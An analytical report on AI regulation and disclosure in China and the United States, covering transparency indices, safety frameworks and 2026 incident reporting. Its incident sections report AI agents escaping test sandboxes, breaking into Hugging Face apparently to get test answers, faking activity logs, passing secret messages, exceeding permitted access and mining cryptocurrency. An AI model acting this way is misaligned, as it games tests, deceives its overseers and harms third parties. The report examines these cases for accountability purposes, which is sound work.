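The ministries began asking for information before the list was final. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and they must also register exports already under way. The requirement covers sales of the technology, licences for use abroad and deals that put its Chinese owner under foreign control. The last category would have included Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a startup with Chinese origins. Chinese authorities forced the companies to undo that deal.

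The form asks for the recipient, the intended use, the secrecy grade and a code identifying the technology. ChinaTalk believes the ministry is collecting evidence to decide which exports to license. The code could also alert officials that a company has a model above one of the thresholds. But the items ChinaTalk lists do not include safety test results or an account of how the model behaves inside the company. A developer that keeps its model in China and sells access online would probably have nothing to register.

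The consultation closed on 15 November. Five days later, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the list as a proposal and said it was not yet settled which technologies the ministries would control or which activities companies had to register. At that point, only the registration duty was in force.

### Voluntary commitments and private frameworks

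Chinese companies have also made safety promises. Zhipu signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Google and other developers. In December 2024 DeepSeek and 16 other companies signed a Chinese set of commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, promising to create safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about their safety work. No regulator enforces these commitments, so a company that broke one would mainly risk embarrassment.

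Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. "Yellow lines" mark early warning signs, and "red lines" mark risks that a developer should not accept. The laboratory then published its own tests of leading Chinese and foreign models, which found that none had crossed a red line. Readers can examine the framework and test results, unlike filings with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), but commercial developers are not required to adopt the framework or take part in the tests.

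Concordia AI has continued to monitor models from outside. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, it presented findings on 47 frontier models from around the world. It warned that leading models could find software vulnerabilities by themselves and that AI had begun to improve itself, according to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026). It also said that AI was shortening research cycles from years to days, leaving people much less time to review the results.

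### Who sees the assessments

| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | Who receives information | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Guidance | Authorities, for incidents; no named recipient for the test reports in version 1.0 | The frameworks, and any product information that companies publish |
| Cybersecurity incident rules | Binding | Provincial CAC office, in most cases | No general right to see reports |
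| Ethics review | Trial guideline | The reviewers | No routine publication announced |
| May policy on agents | Policy | No regular report to the state | The policy; users should also learn about agents' decisions |
| Agent safety standard | Being drafted | Undecided | Undecided |
| Industry ministry benchmark | Being built | The ministry's research centre, presumably | No plan to publish scores announced |
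| Life-cycle standards | Announced | Undecided | Possibly risks, incidents and security flaws |
| Export registration | In force until the new list takes effect | Commerce ministry | No public register announced |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework | Voluntary | The developer that uses it | The framework and the laboratory's published tests |

### Are China's regulators strict or lenient?

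Many foreign observers see China as a strict regulator of AI. It has rules on algorithms, synthetic media, chatbots and labels. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, notes that China's testing requirements delayed some early models and drove some companies out of generative AI. But he also argues that a country can regulate AI well and still compete. According to Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It's also keeping it in line* (2026), Chinese institutions produced 35 notable models in 2025, compared with 59 in the United States.

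In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar at the University of Southern California, argues that China's AI rules offer the public little protection and mainly signal to industry that the government supports its growth. She calls this approach strategically lenient. It may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage, but regulators may then fall behind the technology and fail to prevent serious accidents.

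What regulators can block or punish is better evidence of how strict China's AI rules are than the success of Chinese companies, which would be expected under either lenient rules or well-designed strict ones. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the market because of its political answers, and it runs large enforcement campaigns, so its regulation of public speech is hard to call lenient. But a developer that trains a dangerous model and keeps it in-house faces mostly recommendations. Zhang's argument that China regulates AI leniently is therefore much stronger for severe risks than for public speech.

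Zhang wrote before the 2026 measures. A demanding, properly enforced standard for agents would be evidence against her account, but the promised transition periods and room for error are more consistent with it. They may also be sensible, since officials have little experience of testing for loss of control and could easily write a bad rule.

### The proposed general AI law

China has no general AI law. The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 included sending a draft to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, but its 2025 plan referred only to legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. Chinese legal scholars have published their own drafts, which have no official standing.

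Interest in broader legislation seems to have revived in 2026. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into it, The Straits Times reported. In November Wang promised faster work on laws covering data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. That sounds more like several laws than one, and neither official is reported to have said whether new legislation would cover models that companies use only in-house.

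## How much do companies disclose beyond what the law requires?

Three comparisons published between December 2025 and July 2026 found that American companies, on average, tell the public more about their AI than Chinese companies do. But the American companies include both the most open developer and some of the most secretive. The two countries' companies also disclose different things. DeepSeek and Alibaba had published more about the design of their models than OpenAI or Google, while Anthropic and OpenAI had published more about risks.

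Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to disclose some of what American companies used to publish voluntarily. Chinese companies must file a lot of information with the state, but most of what they publish about their models is voluntary.

### Thirteen companies and 100 questions

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) is the most detailed comparison. It scores one flagship model from each of 13 companies on 100 questions about what the company had made public, with one point for each adequate disclosure. Thirty-four questions concern the resources that went into the model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use after release. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies could then reply, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

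The final average was 40.7. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, followed by the American startup Writer with 72 and Israel's AI21 Labs with 66. All three mainly sell to businesses, which may demand more information before they build a product on someone else's model. The table gives total scores for IBM and seven frontier developers, and the percentage of points each earned on selected subjects.

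| Subject | IBM | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek | Alibaba | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total score** | 95 | 46 | 41 | 35 | 31 | 14 | 32 | 26 | 41 |
| Where the training data came from | 100 | 25 | 33 | 8 | 33 | 0 | 17 | 17 | 31 |
| Size and contents of the data | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Computation and energy | 100 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 22 | 11 | 44 | 11 | 26 |
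| Design of the model | 100 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38 |
| Risks | 100 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 32 |
| Usage after release | 80 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Monitoring after release | 100 | 57 | 43 | 71 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 43 |

Companies disclose least about their training data. Eight of the 13 scored zero for disclosing its size and contents, and only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from saying more. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computation they had used, and the developers thought to use the most tended to reveal the least.

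Companies disclosed much more about what their models could do than about what might go wrong. Twelve published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the same time. Two of those four, Anthropic and OpenAI, are frontier developers. No company gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model.

The average fell from 58 in 2024, but this is weak evidence that companies disclosed less, because 55 of the 100 questions were new and the researchers had made several others stricter. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) nevertheless reports the fall as a decline in disclosure. The actions of individual companies are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take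 part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 per cent of those contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30 per cent in 2025.

The researchers had to compile the reports for both Chinese companies themselves, which may have lowered those companies' scores, since firms that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. A Chinese speaker did an extra search to compensate. The team is based entirely in the United States and acknowledges that some of its questions may assume Western practices and miss how Chinese companies work with their government. No 2026 edition appears to have come out, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting the 2025 results in October.

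### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and judges safety practices as well as openness. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. It asked seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zeng Yi of Renmin University in Beijing, to grade the companies from A to F.

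| Company | Country | Overall grade | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | B- |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D |
| xAI | United States | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F | D- |

The report's text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its table lists a C. The numerical score, 2.28, is just below the value of a C+.

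The information-sharing grade rewards some useful disclosures. Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user types anything) and a full description of how its models should behave. OpenAI published such a description, xAI published some of its prompts, and the other six companies published neither. But the grade also depends on whether a company signed voluntary commitments, answered the institute's own survey, endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence and supported AI safety laws. A company could therefore publish every test it ran and still lose marks for its policy positions.

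The institute warns that it is "challenging to provide a fair comparison" between the two countries, because American companies often make voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies may respond instead to draft laws and official standards. It therefore gave the graders a summary of the relevant Chinese rules and let them decide how much weight to give them. This difference may well explain why Chinese companies make fewer promises. It is a less convincing explanation for the lack of published risk tests, because a company can file its results with the state and also publish them.

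The Future of Life Institute still listed the summer edition as its latest on 2 December.

### Reports on misuse and new threats

Some companies publish threat reports, which describe new risks involving their products or how people have misused them. OpenAI, for instance, regularly reports on malicious users it has stopped. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 American and Chinese AI companies and found that 60 per cent of the American companies published detailed information of this kind and none of the Chinese ones did.

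The review belongs to a project that wants an American-led "open world" to win the AI race, so the result suits the project's purpose. The result could still be right, and a single detailed report from one of the Chinese companies would disprove the figure of zero. The figure of 60 per cent for American companies is less reliable. If half of the 30 companies were American, it would represent only nine of them, and choosing a few different companies could change it a lot. It also gives a small firm's report the same weight as OpenAI's. The review dates from December 2025 and does not seem to have been repeated.

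The figure of zero covers only public reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) explains that Chinese rules require generative AI providers to promptly inform the authorities when they detect illegal content or misuse. A Chinese company could therefore have reported many cases to the state without disclosing any publicly.

### What the rankings can show

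Disclosure varies more among American companies than between the American and Chinese averages. In the transparency index, the nine American companies average 43 and the two Chinese companies 29, a gap of 14 points, while IBM and xAI are 81 points apart. Much of the American lead comes from IBM and Writer, which are not among the main frontier developers. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI average about 33, four points above the average for DeepSeek and Alibaba.

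Two companies are also too few to represent China. ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot appear in neither index. Baidu, like Microsoft, declined to take part in the transparency index, and Zhipu did not reply.

The indices sometimes disagree. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek more than twice xAI's score on transparency, but the Future of Life Institute's graders put xAI slightly ahead on information sharing. Wan and colleagues credited DeepSeek for technical details about its model and training, whereas the institute's graders looked for system prompts and policy positions.

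Neither index can establish whether a company's statements are true. The institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It gave OpenAI a B- for information sharing in July 2026. California has since alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI kept most of its loss-of-control incidents from the public. Graders working from public documents could not have counted any incidents it withheld.

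A high score also does not mean that a model is safe, or that a frontier developer could earn the same score as easily. IBM estimates that the model it was scored on cost about $10 million to build, far less than the leading developers spend, so rivals had less to gain from its secrets. Still, IBM shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions if it wants to. Wan and colleagues think the five members of the Frontier Model Forum they scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) landed in the middle because large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one.

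### Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1

American developers usually describe a new model in a system card, and Chinese developers in a technical report. The comparison below illustrates how the contents differ, using Anthropic's Claude 4 and DeepSeek's R1, both from the first half of 2025. It uses scores from Wan and colleagues, which cover everything each company had published about its model, including the card or report.

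| Question | Claude 4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the model and how does it work? | Not disclosed in enough detail | Size and detailed architecture |
| How much training data did it use? | Not disclosed | Disclosed |
| What computers did the company use, and for how long? | Not disclosed | Disclosed |
| Did the company test for risks and publish the results at release? | Yes | No |
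| Did it name the outside parties it hired to evaluate risks? | Yes | No |
| Did it measure whether its safeguards worked? | Yes, with published results | No published results |
| How do people use the model? | Some data, including a study of a million conversations | Nothing that earned a point |

DeepSeek's disclosures are much more useful to engineers who want to understand or reproduce its model than to people who want to know whether it could help build a weapon. Anthropic's disclosures are more useful for judging that risk, but readers have to trust its account because it did not publish the code and prompts that would let others repeat its risk tests. Of the 13 companies, only IBM published these. Neither Anthropic nor DeepSeek disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model scored well partly because it had seen the answers.

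Both companies have since released newer models, but the contrast on risk remained in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's graders gave Anthropic a C+ for risk assessment and DeepSeek an F. They found little or nothing to assess at any of the three Chinese companies, but credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developer's or users' wishes.

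Few members of the public will read a system card in full. Free Systems' website *Model Cards* turns system cards into trading cards so that readers can compare the safety evidence for different models and spot gaps in the reporting. This work is useful, but it depends on volunteers or researchers choosing to do it.

### What outsiders can learn from open weights

A company can also release a model's weights so that outsiders can examine the model. At least seven Chinese developers do this with capable models, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report by CNAS, a Washington think tank that considers these models a threat to American security. Most leading American models are available only through an app or an online interface that the developer controls.

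People can test a closed model too, by sending it questions. But the developer may change the model halfway through the study, see what the researchers are asking or close their account. Researchers who have downloaded the weights can:

- keep one version and repeat the same test on it years later;
- run thousands of dangerous requests without asking the company's permission;
- train the model further, to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards;
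- study the calculations inside the model as it produces an answer.

These advantages for verification allowed the US government's testers to evaluate DeepSeek's models in 2025 without the company's cooperation. But the largest open models need expensive hardware that many researchers lack. A downloaded model may also behave differently from the company's own chatbot, which can add filters and instructions.

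A company such as DeepSeek could release all of a model's weights and still disclose little about its own conduct. Researchers cannot reliably reconstruct the training data from the weights, or use them to find out how staff used the model before its release. The weights also don't show which risks managers knew about, who objected or why the company decided to go ahead.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the detailed account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Commercial incentives probably explain much of this. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, so fuller disclosure is possible, at least for a public body.

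The transparency index suggests that a company can release its model weights without being open in other ways. The five open-weight developers in the index score 50 on average, compared with about 35 for the eight closed developers. But three of the five, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average only 30, and IBM and AI21 Labs raise the group's average.

Mistral, which also releases open models, complained that the Future of Life Institute's framework did not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral has a point, because few of the 37 indicators reward a company for letting everyone inspect its model. But a company that publishes its weights can also publish a safety framework or its risk tests, and people who download a model arguably need that information more, since the developer can no longer correct their copy. *New Independent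 Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in a comparison of how leading models behave as autonomous agents.

### How companies have changed their promises

A company that discloses something voluntarily can also stop, and it can rewrite a voluntary promise. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds:

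- Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if necessary. Version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, says only that it would consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors were doing.
- OpenAI's framework now leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.
- Google DeepMind effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
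- Meta also retreated from its commitment to pause.

The companies' best argument is that if one careful developer paused, a less careful one might take the lead. That could be true, and a promise that a company would certainly break under pressure has little value. But if each company's restraint depends on its rivals, they can all continue and cite one another as the reason. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether the condition for a pause had been met, because they would need to know what several secretive companies were doing internally.

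In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each supported being able to slow or halt work on frontier models, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also spoken in support of a pause. They wanted leading companies in several countries, including China, to stop together under terms that others could verify. None of them offered to stop first or defined what should start or end a pause.

Since 2024, the same four companies have reversed their bans on military uses of their technology. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model.

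Other revisions strengthened the frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment (when a model pursues goals its developer did not intend) and the company's own use of its models. Meta published more detail about how it identifies risks, and Anthropic committed to outside reviews of its risk reports. The institute objects that most of the frameworks still lack measurable thresholds and that OpenAI's leadership can overrule the company's internal safety group.

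Companies have sometimes left promises unfulfilled without formally changing them. Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to protect their models' weights from theft. Wan and colleagues cite research which found that by the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 had published nothing to show that they were keeping that commitment. The 2025 index led to a little more disclosure. Eight of its 13 companies described their protections, some for the first time because the researchers had asked.

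Critics can tell when American companies weaken their safety frameworks because the old versions are public. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have published no frameworks of their own, so they have no published thresholds to lower and attract less criticism of this kind. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, pledging to develop a framework, but the institute found two years later that the company still had not published one.

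## When AI systems caused incidents, who found out and how?

In 2026 several AI developers admitted that their agents had got into computer systems belonging to other organisations. The victim of the most serious case made it public. Others became public through company reviews, journalists or a state investigation. In China, companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the state, but foreign researchers revealed two of the three best-known AI cases there.

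### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

- 26 May: by this date, agents in earlier training runs had reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity at about the same time.
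- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a hacking test. Staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
- 5 July: OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service, and shut it down. Hacking tests resumed two days later.
- 11–13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion that week.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the breach without knowing who was responsible.
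- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents.
- 20 July: OpenAI linked them to the breach and told Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI disclosed the breach only a day after making the connection, but for about eight weeks before that, different staff had seen signs of trouble and nobody had put them together. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise in early July that the agents were exchanging messages, or why it mattered, and concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to act sooner. The public learned of the missed warnings on 26 August, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.

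OpenAI might not have made the connection so soon without help from the victim, Hugging Face. By the time OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI system in their evidence. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to analyse the attack because more tightly restricted American models proved less useful, according to The Standard.

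KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it gives no date for those communications. KQED also notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but that no law in force required a developer to tell the public that its model had hacked someone else.

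### What the outside reviewers could examine

On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the analysis and given the researchers access. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Few outside reviews of an AI company have been so detailed.

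But OpenAI also limited what the researchers could review. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, starting on 7 July. Neither period includes the events of May.

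The outside review therefore provides good evidence about the agents but little about the company. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May, and why they let a test continue in June, comes from OpenAI's own report. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the researchers "did a good job" but hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. The researchers may have had good reason to accept the limits, since OpenAI had no duty to let them in.

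### Later disclosures

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Meta has also reported that its systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations.

Journalists found some incidents first. Mission Local reports that in September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. Also in September, after a press report, Google confirmed that an incident had occurred in May.

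Governments could also learn of incidents long after they happened. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that California's complaint against OpenAI cites incidents involving Australian government websites. A portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed in June, but the Australian government learned of it only on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, CBS News reported.

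Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* found that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. Part of the delay arose because OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records for past misbehaviour, and it could not report incidents it had not yet found. But the need for that search also shows that the company had monitored its agents poorly when the incidents took place.

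On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, promising to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain." Four days later, an agent escaped during a training run and used an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two hours before staff intervened. OpenAI had made the incident public by 25 September, according to Press Trust of India. Most of the earlier disclosures had taken much longer.

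By 26 September, OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations possibly affected by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI said that some models had used the internet in unintended ways without breaking into any systems, CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reported.

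By mid-November, two months after OpenAI introduced the framework, it had publicly reported only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it had admitted to California, according to the state. Outside researchers had found fewer cases on their own than OpenAI admitted, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Not every loss of control was necessarily a successful attack, and some of the unpublished cases may have been trivial, but outsiders cannot tell because OpenAI has not described them. If California's figures are right, the public learned about the existence of roughly two-thirds of the cases only through the state's investigation.

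### Did California's law require a report of the July breach?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson added that the Act was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Nobody has reported any death, injury or catastrophic harm from the July breach, so only the Act's deception clause, which has three conditions, could apply.

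1. The model must have used deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring. METR reported that agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, so this condition was probably met.
2. The deception must have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED reads the Act as excluding the kind of test that OpenAI was running. But that test measured skill at hacking, and OpenAI says it did not intend the agents to escape. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion covers only tests meant to find out whether a model will deceive its developer.
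3. The deception must have demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The actual damage was far below the Act's $1 billion mark, which supports Snow's view. On the other hand, the Act asks about risk as well as damage, and OpenAI called the breach the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

The third condition is the most doubtful because the Act sets no threshold for a material increase in risk. The argument for a duty to report is stronger than Snow's short answer suggests, and no court has considered the question. Still, his office receives the reports, and a company that followed its interpretation would have a strong defence.

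If the Act did apply, and the 15 days ran from 20 July, OpenAI had to report by 4 August. The public does not know whether it filed a report, because such reports are confidential and the company did not name the authorities it had contacted. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

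State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach, though he has an interest in saying so. Cal OES does not think OpenAI had to report the best-known AI incident of 2026, so the state's first annual summary of incidents may leave it out.

### What Chinese companies must report

China's main rules on the subject are the CAC's measures for reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

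The measures sort incidents into four grades, and companies must report anything above the lowest. An incident reaches the second-lowest grade, "relatively major", if, for example, it exposes the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Companies usually have four hours to report, but operators of critical infrastructure have one hour and must tell the police and their supervising department.

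The first report covers what happened, the damage, the response and the likely cause. Within 30 days of dealing with the incident, the company must send a fuller account of the causes, who was responsible and the lessons learned. A company faces heavier punishment if it makes the harm worse by concealing or delaying a report. It may receive leniency if it had taken reasonable precautions and reported on time, which gives managers a reason to report incidents.

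The measures do not require the CAC to publish the reports or even disclose how many it receives. A separate law on personal information requires companies to tell people whose data has leaked, unless the company has prevented any harm. Officials can overrule a company's decision not to tell them. The Cybersecurity Law also requires anyone who publishes information about network attacks to follow state rules. A Chinese victim might therefore hesitate to announce a breach as openly as Hugging Face did.

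These rules might not have required a report of an incident like the July breach either. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, far from a million people's records. Chinese officials could still have demanded a report under a general clause covering serious threats to national security or the public interest. As in California, a company's duty to report depends mostly on how much harm has already occurred, so a near miss may not have to be reported, even though it can reveal as much about a dangerous model as an actual disaster.

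### Incidents involving Chinese developers

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that anyone on the internet could access a DeepSeek database with more than a million lines of records, including users' chat histories. They told DeepSeek, which quickly secured the database, then published their findings on 29 January. This was an ordinary security failure, with no AI agent acting on its own, and it happened before the new reporting rules took effect.

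The case of Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, is closer to the American ones. Researchers cited by The Standard said that in August 2026 it got out of an isolated test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about it.

The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) also reports a claim that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test by the Canadian AI company Cohere. The claim needs independent confirmation because Cohere sells models that compete with Alibaba's.

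At least one Chinese company has disclosed an incident of its own. *Let It Flow*, a technical paper that an Alibaba team posted at the end of December 2025, describes how an agent called ROME went beyond its intended limits during training and used the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's security system detected the activity. Few people outside the field would have looked for this account in a long paper about training methods. Other Chinese companies may have published similar accounts that foreign journalists have missed.

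The table brings together the main cases from both countries. A dash means that the cited accounts give no date.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Publication | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, that week; OpenAI, 20 July | 20 July | Yes, but no date given | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face |
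| Anthropic: three organisations | From April 2026 | — | — | — | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: German website | May 2026 | — | — | — | September 2026 | Reuters |
| Google | May 2026 | — | — | — | September 2026 | Journalists |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | — | 10 September 2026 | 10 September 2026 | — | Unclear |
| OpenAI: outside chatbot | 20 September 2026 | Within minutes | — | — | By 25 September 2026 | OpenAI |
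| DeepSeek: open database | By January 2025 | January 2025 | — | — | 29 January 2025 | Wiz |
| Alibaba: ROME | — | — | — | — | December 2025 | Alibaba's researchers |
| Moonshot: Kimi K3 | August 2026 | August 2026 | — | The tester was a government body | By September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute |

### Why fewer published incidents does not mean fewer incidents

Far more of the published cases of AI agents misbehaving involve American agents than Chinese ones, but this difference mostly reflects how likely an incident is to become public. OpenAI published nothing about the warning signs of May and June until July 2026, so a list of published cases made before then would have shown no trouble at OpenAI.

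In late July, KQED reported that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers had disclosed no such incidents, but cautioned that this did not show there had been none. By the end of September, both Google and Meta had confirmed incidents. Their earlier silence was poor evidence that nothing had happened, and there is no obvious reason to treat a Chinese company's silence as better evidence.

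Several of the channels that exposed American incidents are also weaker in China. California's Attorney General obtained the figure of 80 through an investigation and published it in a complaint. In China, the CAC might receive equally damaging information and keep it secret. When Chinese police reported on their inspections of AI services in December, they withheld the companies' names. Foreign researchers partly make up for this, but they mostly test released models, while many of the American incidents happened during training or internal testing.

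Chinese developers may actually have had fewer serious incidents. They have less computing power, so they may run fewer agents at once, and some of their models may be less capable of breaking into a well-defended network. But the public record would look much the same if China kept its incidents confidential. To tell which explanation is right, outsiders would need to know how many incidents companies reported to the CAC, and roughly how many they failed to report or never noticed.

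## Can American voters, courts, journalists and employees hold developers to account?

American voters, courts, journalists and employees have made AI companies reveal things they had kept private, and have sometimes changed what a company does. None of them is known to have stopped a company from training or releasing a frontier model. They usually act after something has gone wrong, and AI companies and their investors spend heavily to influence the politicians who could act sooner.

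### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. AP attributed the result to high prices, the Iran war and worries about government corruption.

Polls seem to disagree sharply about how much AI mattered to voters. In NBC's exit poll, 23 per cent of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But the Republican polling firm Cygnal found AI at the bottom of its list of what drove people's votes, at 1 per cent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Both findings could be right, because a voter can consider data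 centres a major factor and still choose prices as the main reason.

NBC's question, as Nazzaro and Frazin describe it, was about data centres, so Lau and colleagues go a little beyond the evidence when they say voters gave lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. Many people object to data centres for local reasons. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, described in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 28 per cent mentioned environmental damage when explaining their views, and 13 per cent mentioned distrust of AI or the AI industry. Someone who votes against a data centre because of its water use has not necessarily expressed a view on how OpenAI should test its models.

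Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. Some measures restricted construction, while others only expressed opposition. Developers need very large data centres to train frontier models, so the binding measures gave residents an unusual chance to influence AI development before it happened. But a company that one town turns away can build in another, and the votes gave residents no information about the models.

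### What the incoming committee chairs have promised

The majority party chooses the chairs of congressional committees, who set the hearings and direct most investigations. Democrats will take over on 3 January 2027, and several of the expected chairs have said they will look at AI:

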